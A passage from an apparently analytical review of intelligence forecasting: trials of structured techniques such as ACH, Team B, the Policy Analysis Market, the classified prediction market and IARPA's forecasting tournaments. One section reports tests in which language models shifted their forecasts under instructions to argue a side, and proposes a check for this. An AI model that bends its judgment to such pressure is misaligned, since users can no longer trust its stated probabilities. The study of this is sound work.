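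Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages and a complete list of answers. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is convincing for the step in which analysts weigh evidence, but less so for the first step, in which they generate hypotheses, because the task supplied all four. ACH could help a lot when an analyst would otherwise never have thought of the right explanation, and this trial could not have detected that benefit.

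### What the other experiments found

Earlier tests of structured techniques were small and gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments with military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 MITRE experiment with 24 people, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among those without a background in intelligence, while the professionals had shown less of it to begin with.

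If analysts have little confirmation bias, ACH has less to correct. In a later study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked through problems that showed how they weighed evidence. About two thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and 19% relied only on evidence in favor. A larger trial, in which 191 law students assessed a suspect's guilt, found no difference between those who had learned ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

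A more flexible procedure may do better. In an IARPA-funded experiment, people with at least a bachelor's degree worked through problems in a web application. Some had no help, some followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and some used TRACE, which supports reasoning without imposing a sequence. The TRACE group produced the best reasoning. This fits the British analysts' reluctance to follow ACH exactly, but the researchers graded the quality of the reasoning, so the result does not show that TRACE makes forecasts more accurate.

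Before the British trial, Coulthart reviewed the evidence on twelve techniques in a dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong support for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. His more detailed findings gave less support to ACH and brainstorming. Weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is the central step in ACH. Meeting face to face made groups less creative, although Heuer's first step in ACH has analysts brainstorm together. A small experiment with 21 graduate students supported both findings.

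The evidence on ACH has become less favorable since then. Taken together, the six published experiments show little or no overall benefit to judgment, and possibly some harm. The support for devil's advocacy is also disputed. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis, but Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate did not lead people to reexamine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their original view. This may be because people find it easier to dismiss an opponent who they know is playing a part than one who really disagrees with them.

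Many analysts don't use structured analytic techniques. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never did. Analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them, though analysts often complain that the techniques take too long. Training and a belief in the techniques' value made more difference.

### Transparency and breadth

Supporters of structured techniques say accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. The techniques can also show readers how an analyst reached a conclusion and make them aware of other possible outcomes. Artner and colleagues compare an analyst in this role to a football scout, who helps the coach prepare for an opponent but does not predict who will win.

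In two experiments by Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to describe several futures a policymaker may face, not to predict which will happen. But a reader who sees four vivid scenarios will probably estimate how likely each one is, and such estimates tend to be too high. Publishing a probability for each scenario, and making sure they add up to 100%, would reduce this problem. Some scenario experts object that probabilities draw attention away from less likely futures that are still plausible.

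Artner and colleagues ran a pilot review of finished intelligence reports to see whether structured techniques broadened the analysis. Six of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 explicitly used the techniques, as did four of 14 National Intelligence Council papers from the same month and eight of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. These 18 reports generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. Abbot Smith had traced the worst errors about the Soviet Union to the same assumption.

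The result is partly circular because many of the 18 reports used scenarios, and a scenario report describes several outcomes by definition. The reviewers also knew which reports had used a technique, and they did not check which reports turned out to be right. They found that both groups generally met the official tradecraft standards, though unevenly, and that reports with structured techniques were somewhat better at logical argument and at separating assumptions from judgments. But most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample did not explain where their scenarios came from.

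The British trial seems to weaken the claim about transparency. Heuer wanted the matrix to leave an audit trail showing others how an analyst reached a judgment. But 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so an auditor would have learned little from those matrices about why the analysts thought what they did.

### Team B

The most famous trial of competing teams was Team B's rival estimate of Soviet aims. In the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), Team B mainly accused the official estimators of mirror-imaging, or expecting foreign leaders to behave as one's own would. Team B argued that the estimators assumed Soviet leaders regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide because Americans did, when Moscow in fact thought it could fight and win such a war. It also accused the estimators of relying too much on data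 from satellites and other technical means, and too little on what Soviet leaders wrote and said.

These were reasonable challenges, but the exercise was seriously flawed in its design. Team B's task was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than estimated. A capable team can make a good case for many things that aren't true, and the task didn't include looking for a case that Soviet aims were less ambitious.

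In its paper, Team B treated Soviet aggression, caution and cooperation as support for the same conclusion. It took Soviet support for one side in Angola as a sign of growing boldness, attributed Moscow's usual caution to a belief that the balance of power was not yet favorable, and described détente, the easing of tensions with the West, as a strategy for weakening the West. In an ACH matrix, much of this evidence would have been consistent with both Team B's view and the official one, and Heuer would have told the analysts to set it aside.

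Admirers credit Team B with exposing real faults in the CIA's thinking, while critics such as Garthoff point to its poor forecasts of Soviet weapons. The CIA's 1989 evaluation suggests that the exercise pushed in the wrong direction on weapons, since the official estimates already overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernize. The two sides could have settled more of the argument if both teams had written down forecasts that could later be judged right or wrong. Team B did give dates for a possible peak in the Soviet threat, "say, in 1980 to 1983", but this warning is almost impossible to score because it said only that a peak was possible.

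### Giving the techniques to language models

Heuer drew up his matrix because most people cannot keep several hypotheses and a dozen pieces of evidence in mind at once. A language model has much less trouble with this, and it can follow all eight steps of his method, however tedious. It can also estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and use a short program to multiply the estimates. Those estimates could be wrong, but the model has little reason to count the minuses that mark inconsistent evidence instead.

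In one controlled test, a structured procedure did make models more accurate. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, had ten language models identify the culprit in murder mysteries. A procedure based on investigators' techniques beat general-purpose ways of prompting the models in every case, for small and large models alike. The stage that organizes the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the improvement beyond what came from filtering the information. This is encouraging, but a murder mystery has a list of suspects and clues planted by its author, which an analyst lacks when predicting what Beijing will do about Taiwan.

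A broader test gave much less consistent results. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models propose hypotheses for 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. The models worked first without help and then with a library of twelve structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared their answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Weaker models did not reliably benefit more than stronger ones. In some cases the techniques, which are meant to widen the range of hypotheses, seem to have led a model to narrow its list too far.

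The judge in that test rated whether hypotheses were well grounded, varied and useful, but not whether they were true. Its rankings agreed closely with those of human experts. There seems to be no published trial that gives ACH or a similar technique to language models and scores their forecasts of political events, although such a trial would be cheap to run.

Devil's advocacy could cause particular trouble with AI models because an instruction to attack a judgment puts pressure on the model to reach a particular answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports tests of 14 leading models in which those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most easily moved by such pressure. If a model lowers its probability of an invasion from 40% to 20% after being told to argue against one, it may have found a good counterargument or may just be following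 the instruction. To tell the difference, a tester could start again from the same draft and have the model argue that an invasion is more likely. If its final probability depends mainly on which side it was told to argue, the exercise has not improved the forecast.

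## Prediction markets for intelligence questions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the forecast. Agencies use structured techniques to improve how analysts reason, but a market lets traders reason however they like.

### How a price becomes a probability

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a set date, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 60 cents, the market's forecast is about 60%. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes it down. Someone can exaggerate a risk in a meeting without losing money, but a trader who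 buys at 60 cents while believing the chance is below 60% expects a loss.

The price can still differ from what traders believe. If a contract pays $1 in a year and interest rates are 5%, someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening should pay no more than 57 cents. Traders with more money also move the price more, even if they aren't better informed.

Trading also requires someone on the other side. Many markets solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and adjusts its price after each trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known version. A trader who moves the probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns

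$$b\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ if the event happens, and }\ b\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

where $b$ sets how much it costs to move the price. Suppose $b$ is 100 points and the price stands at 50%. A trader who believes 70% expects to earn 8.2 points by moving the price to 70%, but only 6.1 by stopping at 60% and 5.4 by going on to 80%. As with the Brier score, honesty pays best. The sponsor covers the cost, which in this example cannot exceed $100\ln 2$, or 69 points, however many people trade.

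Some markets use points instead of cash. If everyone starts with the same balance, nobody can buy extra influence, and the traders with the most points are mostly those who have forecast well. But careless bets have little consequence, because a trader who loses points only drops in the rankings. There is little evidence on whether points or cash produce more accurate forecasts. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives*, cite one study that found no difference in accuracy and two in which real money did better.

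### The Policy Analysis Market

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, began funding prediction markets in 2001 under a program later named FutureMAP. One contractor, Net Exchange, designed the Policy Analysis Market with Hanson and other economists. Hanson tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

The market would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a paper Polk, Hanson and colleagues wrote before the cancellation, lists five contracts for each country: economic health, civil stability, military disposition, and economic and military involvement with the United States. Five more would have covered American share prices and GDP, world trade, deaths from terrorism and American military deaths. Traders could also have nominated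 "special events" with a clear yes-or-no answer, subject to the operators' approval. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would have judged the outcomes. The designers had wanted to cover the whole world, but the firm's fees were too high.

The most original feature was that people could trade on combinations of events. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the project's website, with these illustrative prices:

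| | Iraq's regime survives a month of war | Iraq's regime does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

If Iraq's regime lasts the month, the chance that Jordan's monarchy falls is $0.30/0.50 = 60\%$. If the regime falls, the chance is $0.05/0.50 = 10\%$. An expert on Jordan who knew nothing about American war plans could trade on the 60% alone. She would pay 60 cents, collect $1 if Iraq's regime lasted and Jordan's monarchy fell, and get her money back if Iraq's regime fell within the month.

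The designers wanted to connect policies to outcomes in the same way, for example by asking how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The prices might not show the effect of a withdrawal, because traders would allow for the possibility that Washington was responding to growing instability in the kingdom. Instability would then look more likely after a withdrawal even if the withdrawal itself reduced it.

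Getting people to trade combinations was also hard. In an early simulation, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tried a market maker that could price combinations. In laboratory tests, groups of six traders used it to set 255 prices in five minutes. The market maker was the most accurate of the designs the team compared.

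### What critics said and what DARPA had planned

On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project at a press conference. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" and said they were relying "on the Web site alone" (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003).

| What the senators said | What the designers had planned |
|---|---|
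| People would bet on events such as Yasser Arafat's assassination | Mostly quarterly measures of stability, military activity and growth; Net Exchange's president had put the assassination in a sample screen as a colorful example |
| Anyone could join, with up to 10,000 traders by January | A trial from September with 100 testers, each given $100, then public trading from January |
| Terrorists could raise money by betting on their own attacks | Limits of a few tens of dollars on each bet |
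| DARPA would not know who the traders were | The same: only the bank holding the money would know |

Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. That is fair about the main contracts, but the critics had grounds for linking the program to terrorism. The website showed the Arafat example, the planned contracts included total deaths from terrorism, and in May DARPA had described FutureMAP to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Even DARPA's cancellation notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gives the aim as using markets "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

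The Pentagon canceled the program the morning after the press conference. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked whether the accusations were correct or whether the designers could drop the most offensive parts. Opposition came from both parties. Voice of America reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the plan "absurd". The office in charge was already in trouble over Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases for signs of terrorism, and the Senate had voted to cut its funding. John Poindexter, who ran the office, resigned within days.

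DARPA also gave technical reasons for stopping. It doubted that traders would keep taking part once the government used prices to prevent attacks, and it worried that adversaries could manipulate the prices. No public trading had begun, so the market's accuracy remains unknown. Looney thought it would have worked best on general economic and political conditions, where many people know something useful, and much less well on immediate threats. He suggested an internal version for government analysts and perhaps a few selected outsiders.

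### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

In 2010 IARPA and the ODNI office that grades analytic reports opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded in points to avoid conflicts of interest. The market attracted about 4,300 participants and 190,000 forecasts, though only a few hundred people took part regularly.

The market's funding expired in 2020 because no agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders concluded that operating a finished system was not a research agency's job. The forecasts had little effect on written analysis. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market.

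Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals, all familiar with the government's crowd forecasting, how such projects could become permanent. They classed 60% of the answers as pointing to bureaucratic politics, such as senior specialists' fear of losing status, 56% to analysts' and policymakers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Difficulty using the system and the opacity of its reasoning each came up in only 8%. The researchers found most of the interviewees through their contacts, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that better software would not have kept the market running.

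Its American successors were public websites that asked people for probabilities directly, without trading. Georgetown University ran one called Foretell, which became INFER at the University of Maryland and then, in 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That has now closed too. According to RAND, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts over the life of the project, and 298 questions were scored against their outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges ODNI to resume crowd forecasting as a complement to ordinary analysis.

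In 2020, the year funding for the American market ran out, the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, an internal site where officials enter probabilities and compete on accuracy.

### Did the market beat the written reports?

While the classified market was running, Stastny and Lehner compared it with 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports were highly regarded and drew on expert analysts from several agencies. The researchers turned 99 forecasts from the reports into questions for the market. They worded 71 of these precisely. For instance, a warning about widespread violence might become a question about whether two groups would have a clash that killed at least 100 people in a week. The other 28 kept the reports' vaguer language.

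Five experienced analysts then gave their own forecasts before reading the reports. After reading, they wrote down the probability they inferred from the report, what it implied in light of later news, and their own updated forecast. Few people had clearance to see the reports, so no question had answers from all five readers, and 16 had only one. The researchers compared these answers with the market price on the day each reader replied.

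| Forecast | Average gap from the outcome |
|---|---|
| Market price | 30 points |
| Reader's own view before reading | 37 points |
| Report's forecast as the reader understood it, with later news | 39 points |
| Report's forecast as the reader understood it | 42 points |

The market had an obvious advantage because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But Stastny and Lehner found that its lead was smaller when the delay was longer, the opposite of what one would expect if later news explained the lead. Giving readers that news closed only a small part of the gap.

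The reports and the market both overestimated how likely events were. Readers of the reports gave 75 of the events probabilities between 20% and 80%, but only 11 of these occurred. The market gave 15 events probabilities between 60% and 80%, and four occurred. The reports' average Brier score was 0.252, no better than assigning 50% to every event.

Mandel replied in 2019 that this score might reflect the readers more than the reports. As the section on extracting forecasts explained, the probabilities readers inferred from the reports tracked their own opinions. Mandel also found that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. Across the five readers, the Brier scores for the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. But the readers had different sets of questions, and anyone who happened to get hard ones would do badly on both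 measures, so the correlation is weaker support for his argument than it looks.

His more damaging finding is that the readers' own forecasts before reading had an average Brier score of 0.194, not significantly different from the market's, and their forecasts after reading were marginally better than the market's. The Brier score is a better guide here than the average gap in the table, which puts the market seven points ahead of the readers' first forecasts. Forecasters can reduce their expected gap by overstating their confidence. Someone who believes 80% expects a gap of 32 points if she says 80% and only 20 if she says 100%. Overstating her confidence would not improve her expected Brier score.

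Mandel listed other differences that could favor the market. Unlike the people who wrote official reports, its traders volunteered, chose their own questions, revised their forecasts when they liked and got clear feedback.

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that someone who wanted a probability for one of these events would have done better to use the market price than to infer a figure from the report. It does not show that the traders collectively knew more than the analysts who wrote the reports, or even more than one experienced colleague. The reports may also have been useful in ways other than forecasting. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's apparent forecast after reading it, and in 32 of these the new view was more accurate. Mandel proposed giving analysts and the market identical questions and having the analysts answer in numbers, or in official probability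 words with agreed numerical meanings.

### A real-money market on geopolitics

Strijbis and colleagues ran three rounds of a real-money market in 2023 and 2024, covering 55 events that included elections, ceasefires and a possible Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Each participant received €10 to trade with. The average payout was about €11 a round, and the largest was €198. For most of each round the Brier score was between 0.04 and 0.06. Most of the events were unlikely, which makes a low score easier to get. The market overestimated their chances by about ten percentage points on average.

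For about two dozen forecasts, Strijbis and colleagues could compare the market with two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, which average people's stated probabilities and give more weight to people with good records. The market scored 0.046 and the sites 0.073, where lower is better. Almost 90% of the market's lead came from Argentina's presidential election, in which it gave the winner, Javier Milei, better odds. On the 14 forecasts that did not concern elections, the sites did slightly better, scoring 0.013 to the market's 0.017. Strijbis and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. A further reason for caution is that the researchers coded every event in those 14 forecasts, the ones closest to the questions in intelligence reports, as not having happened.

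Forecasters in IARPA's public tournament, the closest rivals to the classified prediction market, reportedly beat it. They stated probabilities instead of trading, so there is no good evidence yet that trading itself makes geopolitical forecasts more accurate.

### Manipulation, thin trading and insiders

A foreign government might want to manipulate a market's price to mislead people who rely on it. Anyone who corrects a false price can expect to profit, but this protects the market only if informed traders are watching and have enough money. The Policy Analysis Market had a budget of $50,000 to subsidize trading. Had the operators spread this evenly over a hundred simple markets using Hanson's formula, someone could have pushed a forecast from 20% to 80% and lost only $1,000 if the event did not happen. The low betting limits would have forced a manipulator to use many accounts, but they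 would also have limited the traders trying to push the price back. A classified market keeps foreign governments out more effectively, though an official could still try to move the price on a question in which their own office has a stake.

Markets on obscure questions may have too few traders to produce a useful price. Polk and colleagues expected thin trading even with 10,000 participants, because there were so many combinations to trade. An automated market maker always provides a price, but if nobody informed has traded, that price is just the sponsor's starting guess. Still, a market may not need many traders, as Strijbis and colleagues cite a case study in which markets with more than 16 participants were well calibrated. An agency could therefore publish the number of active traders beside each price, so readers know when to ignore it.

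Insiders are a problem mainly when they can cause the event or when their trades reveal secrets. Looney answers the fear that terrorists would profit from their own attacks by arguing that the limits on bets are small and that terrorists could already make much more in ordinary financial markets. Trades that reveal secrets are a harder problem. An official who knows about a planned raid and buys contracts on it makes the price more accurate, but the rising price could also warn the target. This risk is much smaller on a classified network, where the traders' inside knowledge is the main reason to have the market.

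Prediction markets also cover only the questions somebody thinks to ask, and no trading rule can fix this. A market with no contract on an event gives no warning of it, just like the estimates that never mentioned Berlin or Korea.

### Using the price to judge an analyst

Even an imperfect market can help an agency evaluate its analysts, because it provides a second forecast of the same event on the same day, which the Canadian study lacked. Suppose an analyst says 30% when the market price is 50%, and the event does not happen. The analyst's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.25. The average difference over many questions shows whether the analyst's forecasts were better than the market's, and hard questions raise the errors of both.

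The price can also hint at whether the analyst is right, months before the outcome is known. If it drifts from 50% toward 30%, other people are moving toward the analyst's view, although they could all be wrong. The hint is weaker if the traders have been reading the analyst's reports.

An analyst who can see the market price can match the market's score by copying that price, and so can an AI system that searches the web. The evaluator therefore needs a forecast made before the forecaster sees the price. If that is impossible, the fairest test is to check whether the forecaster or the market came closer to the outcome on only the questions where they disagreed.

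## IARPA's forecasting tournaments

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program, which ran from 2011 to 2015, was the public tournament whose forecasters reportedly beat the classified market. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* dates IARPA's creation to 2006, after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. IARPA is part of ODNI but does not write estimates. ACE's goal was to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts" by combining many people's judgments, according to IARPA's program summary, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*.

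### How the tournament worked

Five university-based teams entered. Each recruited its own volunteers, decided how to train them, and combined their forecasts into probabilities that it sent to IARPA every day. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. Those who forecast at least 25 questions in the first year received $150, regardless of their accuracy.

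*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes how IARPA chose the questions. Each had to matter to American policy and have a clear outcome, and generally had to resolve within a year. IARPA dropped questions about events it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they were too easy. It released four or five questions a week, and they stayed open for 114 days on average. About two thirds were yes-or-no questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Others offered several outcomes or were conditional. For conditional questions, only forecasts whose condition came true counted.

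Volunteers could change a forecast whenever they liked, and each forecast stood until they changed it. Their score on a question was the average of their daily scores while it was open, which rewarded moving toward the right answer early. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. Someone who says 50% for the first 50 days and 90% after that scores $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.13$. Someone who makes the same change after 20 days gets a better (lower) score of 0.058. The tournament used the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, but scores here are on the 0-to-1 scale, so they are half as large.

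The benchmark was the simple average of a control group's forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Good Judgment's best combined forecasts beat this average by 60% and the other teams by 40%. In that comparison, the control group was Good Judgment volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to work alone without training. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of cases, counting each day separately. The Canadian analysts reached 94%, but their reports included many near-certainties of the kind IARPA had tried to exclude. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year.

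### Training, teams and superforecasters

Good Judgment randomly assigned most of its volunteers to different working conditions, so it could measure which conditions improved their forecasts. These are average Brier scores from the second year, for questions open for at least a month.

| Volunteers | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
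| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The training took about 45 minutes and taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average any estimates they could find from polls, models and experts, and to beware of overconfidence. Surprisingly, such a short course helped for the whole of a tournament year, which lasted eight to ten months. In the second year, however, it made little difference to people already in teams, except midway through the period when a question was open.

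Team members worked together only online. They shared news articles and criticized each other's reasons, but they did not have to agree on a forecast. In the first year, some other people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than those who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than the teams, so discussion seems to add something beyond knowing what the crowd thinks. Moore and colleagues suspect that the teams did well partly because their members were not friends or colleagues and had no reason to get along except to forecast accurately. If so, an agency may not get the same benefit from a team of analysts who share a manager.

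The superforecasters were the top 2% of each year's volunteers. After the first year, the project put the best 60 into five teams of 12. Their scores did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had mostly been lucky. Some of their lead came from effort, since superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) found that frequent updating was the strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy. Good forecasters also tended to know more about politics, score higher on intelligence tests and change their minds more readily.

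The contribution of the elite teams themselves is harder to determine. The project gave its best forecasters talented teammates and the flattering title "superforecaster" at the same time, and it had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who got neither. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the title.

Tetlock and colleagues give rough sizes for the other contributions. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters improved accuracy by about 10% over the other teams. Training improved it by about 10% over no training, and teams or prediction markets by about 10% over working alone. Better statistical methods improved it by 35% over a simple average. These figures have different baselines, so they don't sum. If the gains from training, teamwork and statistics compounded, the error would fall to $0.9 \times 0.9 \times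 0.65 = 0.53$ of the control group's, an improvement of 47%. The superforecasters may explain much of the rest of the 60%.

### How well they knew their limits

Moore and colleagues studied the calibration of 494,552 forecasts from the first three years, excluding superforecasters. For each forecast, they took the outcome the volunteer thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes occurred.

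| Volunteers | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overall overconfidence was about 3 percentage points according to the paper's summary, but 2.1 in its detailed results. Training and teamwork together reduced it to about 1 point. Training helped mainly by making people less confident, while teamwork helped mainly by making them right more often. Even untrained forecasters who worked alone were less overconfident than people in earlier studies of judgment, which found about 9 points of overconfidence on average.

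Volunteers did worst when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Many of the failed forecasts were made soon after a question opened, when a lot could still change. Calibration was no better among people with two or three years of experience than among those with one, so it is unclear how much the regular feedback helped.

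### Combining five forecasts

Individual volunteers were a little too confident, but the average of their forecasts was too close to 50%. Good Judgment's statisticians corrected this by moving the average toward 0% or 100%.

Suppose five people put the chance of a ceasefire at 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. The average is 70%. The formula that Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian forecasts, with an exponent of 2, turns this into

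$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.84$$

The best reason for doing this is that the five may know different things. Suppose they all start at even odds, and each then learns something that raises the chance to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If they all read the same newspaper story, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% is the right answer. If each found an independent clue, the combined odds are $(7/3)^5$, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. The average is 70% in both cases, because averaging doesn't account for whether people agree for the same reason or for different ones.

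The right exponent is 1 for the shared newspaper and 5 for the five separate clues. Real crowds are somewhere in between, so the project estimated the exponent from data. Random errors also pull averages toward the middle, because someone who should say 95% can easily be 20 points too low but can't be more than 5 points too high.

Adjusting the forecast from 70% to 84% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 if there is a ceasefire and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if there isn't. The adjustment improves scores on average only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. If everyone in the crowd had read the same mistaken story, the adjustment would make the crowd's score worse.

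The project's actual rule averaged the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which here gives 71% instead of 70%. It also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records. Superforecasters gained little from such formulas, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. This may be because they had already shared most of what they knew with their teammates.

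### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

The tournament's most famous result is that its top forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%. The figure became public on November 1, 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done that much better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. He did not say which questions they had answered or how their forecasts were scored.

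The comparison people usually cite in support of Ignatius's claim came later. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and his colleagues compared Good Judgment with the classified prediction market on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. They add that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius may have been describing an earlier, unpublished comparison.

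In Goldstein's study, the method that beat the price in the analysts' market combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to the better forecasters and pushed the result away from 50%. The study therefore did not compare superforecasters alone with analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, reports how other ways of combining the public forecasts performed in the same study.

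| Good Judgment method | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighting formula | 34.7% more accurate |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

When both groups used a market, the gap roughly disappeared. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from the formula, and the analysts might have gained as much if someone had applied a similar formula to their stated probabilities. Goldstein's team also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, although several other formulas came within 2% of it.

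The gap has other possible explanations. Thin trading may have made the classified market's prices less accurate. Analysts may also have treated the market as a break from their normal work and traded on subjects they knew little about, so its prices may not reflect expert opinion. People also tend to give secret information more weight than it deserves. Good Judgment paid its volunteers a little, while the analysts traded for points.

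Good Judgment now says it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and admits that imprecise wording on its website added to the confusion. The remaining claim is still awkward for the agencies, because members of the public who read the news did about as well on these questions in a prediction market as people with security clearances. But IARPA needed questions whose outcomes would be clear to the public, and secret information may be more useful for other questions, such as what a government has privately decided.

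### Adding machines and reasons

IARPA later tried to improve on ACE with its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams built systems that combined people's forecasts with those of computer models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for one system, SAGE, from 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters also did better when they could see a model's forecast than when they saw only the historical data.

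Those models were mostly statistical tools that extrapolated from past figures, such as commodity prices. They are a poor guide to today's language models, which can read the news and enter forecasting contests on their own. But the result suggests that it is useful to have a model supply a starting forecast and people adjust it for what the past figures leave out.

The other program, CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), addressed a complaint about ACE. An official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither ACE nor the classified market had gathered systematically. CREATE funded software for writing well-reasoned reports in groups. It supported SWARM, the project that tested how closely graders agree, and TRACE, the web application that led to better reasoning than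 a fixed technique.

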